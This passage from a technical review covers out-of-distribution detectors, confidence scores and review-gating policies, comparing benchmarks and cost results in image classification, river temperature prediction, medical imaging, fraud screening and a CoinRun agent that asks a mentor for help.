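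Density models flag inputs that would be rare in the training data, but they supply only one of the two densities in the density ratio. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, gives a simple example in which ordinary values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and shifted values follow one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although −2 is about 400 times more common among ordinary values than among shifted ones. In random pairs of one shifted and one ordinary value, the model gives the shifted value the more suspicious score 86% of the time, compared with 92% for ranking higher values as more suspicious.

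### Judging detectors by the failures they catch

Jaeger and colleagues built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, to compare confidence scores from fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. They argue that outliers and classifier failures overlap only partly, so a test based on outlier labels rewards a detector for passing an ordinary image that the classifier gets wrong and for flagging a shifted image that the classifier gets right. In a gate, the first lets an error through unnoticed and the second wastes a review. Tests of OOD detection also used new classes almost exclusively and left out milder shifts, which may be more common in use.

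Jaeger and colleagues also object that methods that change how the classifier is trained change which mistakes there are to detect, so such a method can score well by adding easy ones. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, had beaten Monte Carlo dropout on failure AUROC in its original paper, and they reproduced that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the average error rate on kept cases (AURC) was lower with dropout, at 6.7% against 7.3% with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs.

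FD-Shifts tests 13 scores on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. The shifts range from new subtypes of known classes, through 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, to entirely new classes. No score from the literature beat plain softmax confidence, the largest class probability, across this range. The table gives AURC (lower is better) for softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, using a vision transformer, a type of image network, trained on CIFAR-100.

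| Test images | Largest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance did better only on some new-class tests. Even those tests favored distance, because Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images. A live gate has to handle those mistakes too, and distance ranks them worse.

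They also found that a numerical fault had been lowering softmax's measured performance. At the default 32-bit precision, the scores of many very confident predictions round to exactly 1, so those predictions can't be ranked against each other. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, failure AUROC was 85.9% at 32 bits and 94.9% at 64. This setting could harm an operator's failure detection more than choosing the wrong detector would.

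### The case against using a classifier to detect shift

Jaeger and colleagues object to making shift the target of detection. Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because its training never required it to distinguish them from familiar ones.

For distance methods, their main experiment measures the best result any detector could get from a network's features. They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of ordinary and OOD images, which no real detector would have, and tested it on new images from the same sources. On the harder sets, even this "oracle" did not fully separate the two. Its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect with the largest network they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data.

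Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because most features are irrelevant to any given shift. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that best detected one OOD dataset made the detector worse on others, so an operator cannot choose them before knowing what shift will occur. In a small demonstration with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs from images of the trained classes with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing.

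Confidence scores were sometimes low for familiar kinds of images and high for unfamiliar ones. Photographs of several objects are common in ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which these networks were trained, but the right label is unclear and the networks gave them low confidence. Their scores overlapped heavily with those of images from new classes (an AUROC of about 60%). Images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got about the same confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

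Li and colleagues tested the common remedies as well:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of outliers improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by more than 10%.
- Adding an "unseen" class worked when the new inputs resembled the examples used to train it. A network that learned this class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which were closer to its known class of porcupines.
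- Measuring uncertainty about the network's own parameters, which is what ensembles approximate, became less useful as the training set grew. With enough data the plausible networks all agree, including on inputs that none of them has learned to handle.

The argument is strong where the classes are new, since every unflagged case is then an error. It is weaker as an objection to a gate, because these tests count flagging a photograph with several objects as a false alarm, even though the classifier may well mislabel it and reviewing it might be worthwhile. One of the language tests has the opposite problem. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs in the SNLI collection, and the test counts these as misses. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have answered many of them correctly.

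The limit that the oracle reveals also applies only to detectors that use the classifier's features. A separate detector could use other information. For example, the eye clinic could probably identify every scan from its new scanner by the device name in the file.

### Faults in the benchmarks

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds directly to Li and colleagues and presents its result as complementary to theirs. It reports that one widely used benchmark had included a class from the training data in its "OOD" set. Detectors correctly classified those images as familiar, so they scored an AUROC of 33%, worse than guessing. Fixing the error raised the score to 91%. The gap between an oracle and real detectors remained on other data, so the paper supports the main argument while showing that some reported failures are errors in the test.

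*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) removed such mistakes from 11 older OOD datasets. With thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images, this cut the average share of OOD images that got through from 22.6% to 12.2%. The paper also introduces a harder test made from images in ImageNet's own validation set. All 21 detectors let through at least 64.4% of the new OOD images on every network tested. The network that did best on the older datasets let through 21% of the OOD images in those datasets and 65% of the new ones.

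In the cost model's terms, the best result on the new test is a detection rate of about 36% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The worked example assumed a detection rate of 70%. Using 36% instead would double the break-even shift frequency, from 0.67% to 1.3%.

Other results are inflated because some detectors combine signals from several layers of a network using weights fitted to examples from the same OOD dataset on which they are later tested. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) refitted such combinations on some datasets and tested them on one that was not used for fitting. More elaborate combinations scored higher under the usual evaluation but not on the unseen dataset, because the fitted detectors had learned to recognise particular datasets. The more common practice of tuning a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation set did not inflate scores in this way.

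### Where the large comparisons stand

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) is the closest successor to FD-Shifts. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran 22 scores under the same protocol and sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their measured distance from the training images. They used AUGRC as well as AURC, which answers much of the objection to Jaeger and colleagues' measure.

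Scores based on probabilities were again the best at catching errors on ordinary images, for both types of network tested. On new classes, the best score depended on the type of network and on how far the new classes were from the training data. For convolutional networks, an older design, the largest logit and the energy score did best on near shifts, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on far ones. For vision transformers, most of the best scores measured how much of an input's features a compressed description of the training features fails to capture.

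Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would suit a network from the geometry of its features on training data, without using OOD examples. Between two related convolutional networks, this cut the loss from a poor choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of detectors did about as well as a predicted shortlist of the same size.

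Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that differ only in training, and likewise found that no detector was best in every case. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks. It did best on networks trained with the original recipe, the kind on which developers usually test detectors. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the 76% reached with the original recipe, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further.

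Their results also show why methods can rank differently at detecting shift than at detecting errors. Softmax confidence separated new classes from correctly classified ordinary images with an AUROC of 91%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 68%. Confusing new classes with misclassified images lowers a method's score on a shift-detection benchmark, but it does little harm in a gate, because both kinds of image need review.

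Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested whether adding distance to confidence helps catch errors. The classifier got 708 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images wrong. The table shows how many errors remained among the images that each score rated most reliable.

| Images kept | Entropy | Distance | Both, plus largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 461 | 286 |

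If a person reviews the other 1,000 images in the last row, they see 427 errors when the images are chosen by entropy and 247 when they are chosen by distance. With a perfect reviewer, review therefore breaks even at a cost per image of 43% of the cost of an error for entropy and 25% for distance. Adding distance to the confidence scores made the ranking worse, perhaps because noise in the distances reordered the many images for which the classifier's confidence was close to 100%.

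Using distance also made it harder to guarantee a low error rate from few labels. With 250 labelled images and a 5% limit on the error rate, entropy had a certifiable threshold that kept 71% of the test images. Neither score that used distance had any certifiable threshold, so a gate using either one would have sent every image to review.

This result comes from a single training run on ordinary images without shift, and the distance used ignores correlations between features. It is therefore not evidence against Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detectors in general. It does agree with the larger studies that distance is a poor way to find mistakes on familiar inputs.

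### Tests beyond image classification

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. It held out one group of materials at a time, such as halides or cubic crystals, and treated that group as the shift, which gave 264 combinations of task, network and shift. The networks output a number instead of class probabilities, so they have no softmax confidence, and every detector worked from the features.

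The best detector averaged an AUROC of 53% at telling the held-out materials from ordinary ones. To find out why, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng trained a classifier on labelled examples of both, much as Li and colleagues did. On two of the five tasks, the classifier averaged 60% and came close to 100% on some shifts, so the features contained information that the detectors did not use. On the other three tasks, it did no better than guessing. Those networks' features had lost whatever distinguished the held-out materials, so no detector that relies on them could tell the two apart.

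The networks made larger errors on the held-out materials in only 153 of the 264 combinations, so there was often little for a gate to catch. In those 153 combinations, the best detector's AUROC rose by about 18 points for each doubling of the error.

The same scores were more useful for deciding when to abstain. On a scale where 0 means discarding predictions at random and 1 means always discarding the worst first, eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, and seven beat random discarding in at least 86% of combinations. A detector that is nearly useless at recognising a shift can therefore still tend to flag the larger errors, which is what gating requires. However, the abstention figures come from one training run, and even the best detector missed almost two-thirds of the possible gain.

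A score can also be trained to predict errors directly, though it may fail on new data. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) tests this on models that answer questions about images. The answering model can zoom in, and the parts it enlarges serve as evidence. A smaller model estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the enlarged parts contain the relevant object, and whether the answer fits them. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these three estimates. Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the score on one open model's answers about photographs and financial documents, then applied it unchanged to five new datasets and to two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

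The ranking of the scores carried over. On a mixed set that includes diagrams, tables and aerial images, Gemini 3 Pro could answer 12.2% of questions within a 5% error limit using the fuller score, compared with 1.2% using a score trained only to predict correctness. At the main reported error limits, the fuller score gave higher coverage (the share of questions answered) in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. But coverage was often low. On photographs taken by blind people, Gemini 3 Pro could answer only 8.1% of questions even with a 20% error limit.

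Those figures use the best threshold for each dataset, which an operator would not know in advance. Rodriguez and Rohrbach therefore also fixed one threshold on data similar to the training set and applied it to o3's answers on all five new datasets. A correct answer counted for 1 point, a wrong one for −2, and an abstention for 0. Using the fuller score yielded an average of 12.2 points per 100 questions, compared with 6.6 for the simpler one.

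They did not compare this with an ungated model, but o3's accuracy on each dataset gives a good estimate of how one would have scored. Answering everything would have averaged about 7.5 points, which is better than the simpler score and worse than the fuller one. The results differed greatly between datasets. On high-resolution photographs, where o3 was right 82% of the time, answering everything would have earned 46 points, compared with 18 for the fuller score. On the blind users' photographs, it would have lost about 59 points, while the fuller score gained 6. The ranking transferred better than the threshold, since one fixed threshold was far too strict for the easier dataset.

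### From a ranking to a review decision

*SABRE* (2026), a study of how to choose detectors on a limited budget, notes that researchers in this field often assume a detector that works on a benchmark will work as well in deployment. The experiments with new datasets and new training recipes give good reason to doubt this assumption. Even a ranking of detectors that still holds in deployment leaves out two quantities that the cost model needs.

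The designers of a benchmark choose the shift frequency, meaning the share of inputs that are shifted. MOOD, for example, uses equal numbers of ordinary and shifted materials. If half of the incoming images were shifted, 88% of the flags from the best detector on Fi-ImageNet-1k would be correct, but if only 1% were shifted, 7% would be.

The other is the value of a human answer, since none of these tests includes a person. In the SIEVES scoring, an abstention earns nothing, so the model should answer whenever it is more than 67% likely to be right. If a reviewer instead answered every abstained question correctly and each review deducted 0.2 points, an abstention would be worth 0.8 points and the model should answer only above 93%. The threshold that looked far too strict for the easy photographs might then be about right. If the reviewer were no more accurate than o3 on the questions it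 handed over, review would score lower than letting o3 answer them.

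## Experiments that compare whole review policies under shift

Some experiments compare complete policies, each with its own rule for sending cases to review, on the same set of cases. They can show whether a better score leads to better decisions. They can also show whether review is worth its price, but only if they set that price. Most do not, though Yu and colleagues' study of river temperatures does.

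### A river model with a price on every outcome

Yu and colleagues studied the Columbia River at The Dalles in Oregon, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. For each day from August to November, their model uses weather and river flow to predict whether the water is above 18°C. They trained it on data from before 2011, and it was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days from 2015 onwards. The penalties are again 100 units for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. These values are illustrative, not measured. The table shows the results when the expert is always right.

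| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ungated model, warning when a warm day is more likely than not | 0% | about 2.6 |
| Ungated model, warning threshold adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule | 31% | 0.416 |
| Learned risk model | 44% | 0.567 |
| Full review | 100% | 1 |

Chow's rule here uses the main model's probabilities. The learned risk model is a small separate model that estimates the chance of error from six groups of signals, including confidence, disagreement among the main model's components, and distance from the training data. Two versions of learned deferral, adapted to a fixed model, cost 1.048 and 1.310, both more than reviewing every day.

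Most of the possible cost reduction required no reviewer. Adjusting the warning threshold lowered the cost from about 2.6 to 0.596, and Chow's rule then lowered it by another 0.18. The learned risk policy's cost was 78% lower than the unadjusted model's but only 5% lower than the adjusted model's, so how useful review appears depends largely on the baseline.

The learned risk model ranked errors slightly better than plain confidence did (an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869), but its cost was 0.15 higher, with extra reviews accounting for 0.13 of that. A "safe" answer is reviewed if its estimated chance of error is above 1%, so confusing a 0.5% risk with a 2% risk changes the decision while barely affecting the ranking. The learned model had to estimate these small probabilities from only 1,195 days, with errors on about 8% of them.

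Chow's rule has a small advantage of about 180 units over the whole test period, less than the cost of two missed warm days. The advantage also depended on the prediction model. The learned risk policy had a lower cost than Chow's rule for six of the 13 models. With a model that Yu and colleagues had deliberately made overconfident, the cost was 1.478 for Chow's rule and 0.566 for the learned policy. But using the labelled days only to recalibrate the model's confidence, separately for "warm" and "safe" answers, worked about as well as using all six groups of signals.

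Review did not lower the total cost when a miss cost little. When the cost of a miss was set at 5 instead of 100, the learned risk policy cost 0.275 a day, compared with 0.268 for the unadjusted model. At a miss cost of 10, the policy cost 19% less than the model. The task was also fairly easy. A model that used only the month was right on 94.1% of days. The main model was right less often, but the researchers had withheld the calendar from it. An operator could have improved the main model for free by giving it the calendar before paying for review.

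### The same model on other rivers

Yu and colleagues then applied the model unchanged at ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The learned risk policy includes a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. If a day is further from the training data than 95% of training days are, the policy assumes the model is at least 50% likely to be wrong, which at these prices always triggers review by a perfect expert.

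The detector flagged every day at every station, so the detector-gated policy amounted to full review, at a cost of exactly 1 per day. It had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations. One version of learned deferral had a lower cost at the other two, on the Clearwater and Snake rivers. Chow's rule, the best policy on the home river, never had the lowest cost elsewhere. It sent only 8% to 36% of days to the expert, because the model's confidence stayed high while its predictions were failing.

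At its strictest setting, the detector flagged only 1.2% of days on the home river and still flagged all ten new stations. This suggests using Chow's rule for ordinary days and the detector for unfamiliar ones, a combination the study does not report. On the home river, the detector would add at most one review for each day it flagged, or about 0.43 reviews a day at most. At the new stations, the combination would amount to full review.

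Full review had the lowest loss of the policies tested, but an untested policy could probably have done better. Several stations had no warm days that season, so a rule that always answered "safe" would have incurred no loss there. Yu and colleagues accept that a system that needs review every day should be calibrated locally before anyone relies on it for long.

The error rate is also a poor measure of harm. Without review, the model's average daily cost was 1.865 at the new stations, compared with about 2.6 at home, even though it was wrong at least four times as often at the new stations. Since a miss costs 100, the model must have missed warm water on fewer than 2% of days, and nearly all of its errors must have been false alarms. The cost would have been much higher if the shift had made the model miss warm days instead.

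*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a detector sends unfamiliar cases to a person. It tunes the detector's boundary, because the algorithm may still do better than the person on cases that are not too far from the training data. Tuning could not have helped in the river study, because the detector assigned no station to the model at any Mahalanobis-distance threshold that Yu and colleagues tried, from flagging 1% of training days to flagging 20%.

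### Imperfect reviewers and fixed quotas

The river model was right on 93.05% of the days that the learned risk policy sent to the expert, so a reviewer should improve accuracy only by being right more often than that on those days. In simulations, reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the accuracy of final decisions from 92.7% to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. These results agree with the prediction, but the test was easy to pass because the simulated reviewers made their mistakes at random.

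The break-even point for cost is very different. With a reviewer who was right 70% of the time, the learned risk policy's cost rose from 0.567 to 1.994 a day. Adjusting the policy for the reviewer's accuracy reduced this to 1.563, still far more than the 0.596 for the ungated model with an adjusted threshold.

Because the simulated mistakes are random, the cost of the unadjusted policy rises linearly with the reviewer's error rate. It passes 0.596 once the reviewer is wrong on more than about 0.6% of reviewed days. It stays below the cost of the ungated model without an adjusted threshold until the reviewer is wrong on about 43% of reviewed days. The required accuracy is therefore 57%, 93% or 99.4%, depending on the baseline and on whether the operator counts errors or their costs.

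Yu and colleagues also tested imperfect reviewers at the ten new stations, requiring each policy to review exactly 10%, 30% or 50% of days. When reviewers were right 80% of the time, neither Chow's rule nor the learned risk policy beat the best competing policy at any quota. With 95% accuracy and a 50% quota, the cost was 1.773 under the learned risk policy, 1.778 under Chow's rule and 1.865 without review, so reviewing half the days reduced the cost by only about 5%. One version of learned deferral had a lower cost, 1.694, with a 30% quota.

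These quotas make every policy look somewhat worse than a cap on reviews would, because they force the expert to check days on which review loses money. Still, the results show that the detector correctly indicated that the model was unsuited to these rivers but gave little help in choosing which days to check. The detector is therefore useful to an operator who can switch to full review or take the model out of service, but much less useful to one with staff to review only a third of the cases.

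### Learned deferral against uncertainty thresholds

Early medical studies of learned deferral did not test it under shift. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) trained 50 networks to make a diagnosis, then fed their outputs and two measures of uncertainty into another network that either diagnosed the patient or deferred. On chest X-rays showing possible fluid around the lungs, this method deferred 36% of patients, while learned deferral without the uncertainty measures had to defer 69% to perform as well on the remaining patients.

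A simple threshold on the networks' disagreement did not work on these X-rays, because all 50 networks chose the same diagnosis for every patient. Liu and colleagues had no data on reviewers' decisions, and they calculated their score for the whole patient group by assuming that every deferred patient received the right diagnosis.

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested this two-stage method under shift and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which show glaucoma. They also compared a learned method that trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, and five methods that set a threshold on an uncertainty score: softmax confidence, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network, and SWAG, which samples several versions of a network's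 weights from the later stages of its training.

The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on glaucoma and on healthy eyes, for the images that the model kept. If a method defers the right images, this figure should rise as the method defers more. On ordinary images, it rose for softmax confidence, the Bayesian network and SWAG. Both learned methods started well but got worse, one from about 15% deferral and the other from about 40%. Monte Carlo dropout got worse throughout.

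Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or random noise to the test images. Blur had little effect. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still worked as intended, and the two-stage method consistently deferred images that the model would have classified correctly.

The learned methods were also hard to adjust. Changing the deferral rate meant retraining with a different deferral cost, and a small change in that cost could change the rate a lot. On corrupted images, lowering the cost sometimes made the one-stage method defer less. Thresholds on the Bayesian network's scores were hard to set too, because the scores were so close together that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

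This is good evidence against these two methods and weaker evidence against learned deferral in general. Neither method used any record of how reviewers perform, so neither could exploit a reviewer's particular strengths. Both assigned deferral a fixed penalty, so they could only learn where the model errs, which an uncertainty score already estimates.

The measure also leaves out what happens to deferred patients. The two-stage method mostly deferred images that showed glaucoma, which Wundram and Baumgartner treat as an unwanted shortcut. In a screening programme, sending likely glaucoma to a specialist may be right, especially as this model missed more than half of the glaucoma cases when it decided alone. A comparison that weighted missed disease and specialist time could rank the methods differently.

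The researchers also had photographs from a camera that was not in the training data, but they did not test deferral on them because no model classified them acceptably. A gate would matter most in this situation. The river model failed just as badly at its new stations, where the detector sent every case to an expert. It is unknown whether any of the seven methods would have sent every photograph from the new camera to an expert.

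### Switching between learned deferral and direct referral

Learned deferral relies on predictions about the model and the reviewer, and both may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system should switch policies according to its uncertainty instead of relying on one deferral strategy. Pearson (2024) describes the methods and experiments in detail in a master's thesis with the same main title.

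The task is to decide whether applications to open a bank account are fraudulent. A first model screens synthetic applications based on real ones and raises alerts, about 12% of which are fraud. A classifier or one of several simulated experts then decides each alert. The switching system estimates how common similar alerts were in the training data, separately for fraudulent and legitimate applications. If an alert is unusual for both classes, the system sends it straight to an expert. Otherwise it uses learned deferral. In both cases it keeps each expert's workload within a limit.

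A second method uses learned deferral for every alert but moves its probabilities towards 50% for unusual ones. Pearson compared both methods with ordinary learned deferral, direct referral of unusual alerts, and random assignment. He simulated shift by scrambling 20% of the test alerts, either slightly or heavily. The table gives the weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1, when five experts together handle 40% of alerts.

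| Change to 20% of alerts | Switching | Softened probabilities | Learned deferral | Direct referral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical features only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Categorical features only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| All features, low noise | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| All features, medium noise | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| All features, high noise | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

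Switching helped most when the noise was strongest, with a cost 18% below that of learned deferral. On those heavily scrambled alerts, the classifier did no better than guessing. The softened method's estimate of the classifier's chance of being right never falls below 50%, so the method can leave a scrambled alert with the classifier in order to use an expert on an ordinary alert, where the expert seems much more accurate. Switching prevents this by ruling out the classifier for any alert flagged as unusual.

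The ranking of the two older policies reversed as the noise grew. In a wider set of tests with weaker or partial noise and a high referral rate, learned deferral beat direct referral 94% of the time. With medium or high noise, direct referral did better 78% of the time. This fits the river results, where confidence worked best on familiar data and a detector was needed elsewhere. When only the numerical features were scrambled, though, the five policies differed little compared with the variation between runs.

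The experiment does not test whether review is worthwhile, because it fixes the number of reviews, assigns them no cost, and leaves an ungated system out of this comparison. A rough calculation suggests why the comparison needs one. The study treats a missed fraud as about 18 times as costly as rejecting a legitimate customer. If 12% of the test alerts were fraud, rejecting every alert, without a classifier or experts, would cost the equivalent of about 4.9 missed frauds per 100 alerts. Only three of the 25 results in the table are lower.

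Scrambled data may also be easier to detect than real fraud, because random changes produce unusual combinations of features. A fraudster who has learned what legitimate applications look like would produce ordinary combinations, so the system would not switch.

### Review load at a second site

The fraud experiment also can't show how shift changes the review load, because its quota is fixed. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. Their system uses five networks to judge whether a thyroid nodule is malignant. If the networks disagree too much, or if their average probability of malignancy is intermediate, the image goes to a radiologist. Otherwise the system recommends a needle biopsy or suggests that none is needed.

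The policy was developed on one public set of 5,000 images and then applied unchanged to 614 images from another. The headline review rates, 31.1% on the first set and 83.7% on the second, come from different settings of the policy. The first setting was designed to let 80% of images pass the disagreement check, and the second, stricter setting was designed to let 50% pass. The table shows the effects of changing the dataset and changing the setting separately.

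| | First dataset, 80% setting | Second dataset, 80% setting | Second dataset, 50% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |

The review rate doubled at the same setting. Part of this increase came from a different mix of nodules. In the first set, 71% were malignant, compared with 38% in the second, and the system reviewed benign nodules more often. If its behaviour on each kind of nodule had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised the review rate to about 44% and lowered the accuracy of biopsy recommendations to about 83%. The rest of the change came from other differences, possibly in the scanners, the patients and how the researchers cropped the images.

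On the second dataset, moving from the 50% setting to the 80% setting saved 127 reviews but added 127 biopsy recommendations, 61 of them for benign nodules. If a radiologist could identify all 61, the 127 reviews would be worthwhile as long as the burden of each was less than about 48% of the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A real radiologist would miss some, so the actual limit is lower. Sadib and colleagues had no later assessments for the images sent to review, so the actual limit can't be estimated from their data.

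Loosening the disagreement check did not reliably reduce the radiologists' workload, either. The 90% and 95% settings sent 74% of the second dataset to radiologists, more than the 80% setting did. Each version also had its own probability limits, and the limits in these two held back more images.

On the first dataset, the simple largest-probability score ranked errors better than the disagreement measure that the main policy used, but using it instead changed the review rate only from 31.1% to 32.3%. *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* similarly reports that confidence methods with different scores on standard measures led to similar performance when they supported doctors. In the thyroid study, moving to a new dataset changed the workload far more than changing the score did.

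### How the experiments represent reviewers

Hardly any of these results include a decision by a real reviewer. The glaucoma and thyroid studies scored only the cases left to the model, and the river study simulated reviewer errors by reversing correct answers at random, regardless of how hard each day was to judge.

The fraud experiment is more realistic in this respect, because each simulated expert's chance of error depends on the details of the application and on the first model's score. *FiFAR* (2023) simulates more reviewers, with 50 fraud analysts whose behavior varies widely, and uses them to compare learned deferral with a confidence-based policy in 300 scenarios. Such data can show which policy makes the best use of reviewers with known strengths, without the expense of having many people label every case.

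These experiments cannot show that people cope with shift better than classifiers do, because the designers decide that in advance. Pearson set the experts' average performance close to the classifier's on training data and notes that noise then hurts the classifier more than the experts. Sending noisy alerts to experts therefore had to help on average, and the experiment tests only how well each policy uses the experts' advantage.

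Records of past clinical readings offer one way around this problem. Google's CoDoC system learns when to accept a diagnostic model's output and when to rely on clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that, in "hypothetical medical settings", CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of de-identified UK mammograms. The clinicians made their decisions during ordinary screening, so the data do not show how they would perform if they received only the cases that CoDoC passed to them.

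A later system stages liver fibrosis, or scarring, from CT scans by choosing between a model and a radiologist. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that the system reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%. On an index where higher is better, it scored 0.92 on internal test data and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external sets. Its score fell much less than the thyroid system's, possibly because it adapts its model to new scans, whereas Sadib and colleagues deliberately kept theirs fixed. The two systems also differ in task and scan type, so a fair test would run the same system on the same new scans with and without adaptation.

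## Experiments with agents that ask for help

When a model misreads one patient's scan, the error does not change the next patient's scan. An agent is a program that takes many actions in a row, and each action helps determine the situation it meets next. For example, a robot that knocks over a cup then has to work in a kitchen with a spill, which its training may not have covered. One unflagged error can therefore raise the shift frequency for the rest of the task. Some errors, such as a crash, are irreversible, and a review that comes afterward costs as much as any other but cannot prevent the damage.

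The risk of missing an error also grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and has a 1% chance of a ruinous error at each. Without a gate, it finishes safely 61% of the time. A detector that flags 70% of those errors, paired with a reviewer who always corrects them, raises this to 86%. Reaching 99% would require a detector that flags 98% of the errors.

### An agent that asks after passing the coin

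*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether asking for help protects an agent that has learned the wrong goal. The agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, on levels where the coin always lay at the far right wall. In the test levels, the coin lay in random places. Reaching it earned 10 points and every other outcome earned 0. The agent kept running to the wall and ignored the coin on the way.

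The helper was a second agent, trained on levels with the moved coin. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the helper chose its action for one time step. The first five rules for asking used the agent's action probabilities or the raw scores behind them, such as the largest probability or the entropy. To set thresholds, Trinh and colleagues ran the agent on the training levels, recorded the value each rule used at every step, and took percentiles of those values. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of the largest probability, the agent asks whenever its largest action probability is lower than it was on 80% of training steps.

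Over 1,000 levels, all five rules did about equally well, and each earned more than the agent without help at every rate of asking, including very low ones. But the rate of asking hardly changed when the coin moved. A threshold that triggered on 20% of training steps also triggered on close to 20% of steps in the new levels. In the cost model, *d* was roughly equal to *f*, so the scores barely detected the shift.

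The timing of the requests was even worse, because the agent asked mostly at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became uncertain only once it had reached the wall, where there was no coin and the level did not end. By then it had already made the mistake of passing the coin.

The next experiment used Deep SVDD, a detector that fits the smallest sphere around its representations of the training observations and scores new observations by their distance from the centre. It did clearly better than the probability rules when applied to the agent's internal features, but only slightly better when applied to the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels.

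Then they tested an agent that asks for help at random, with the same probability at every step. It beat all five probability rules by a wide margin and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so some bring in the helper before the agent has passed the coin. If they had compared the detectors only with the unaided agent, they would have credited the detectors with a benefit that comes just from letting a better player take some of the steps.

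To measure the room for improvement, they trained two more rules directly on the new levels, which no operator could do in advance. Both did far better than every other method, and better even than the helper playing alone. The rule that received the raw image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when a coin was in view and never when it was not. The rule that received the agent's internal features asked less often when a coin was in view (6.1% against 13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was in the test levels. The agent's features probably did not represent the coin at all, because running right was enough to earn the reward during training and the agent had no need to recognise coins. If so, no threshold on those features could have flagged a misplaced coin.

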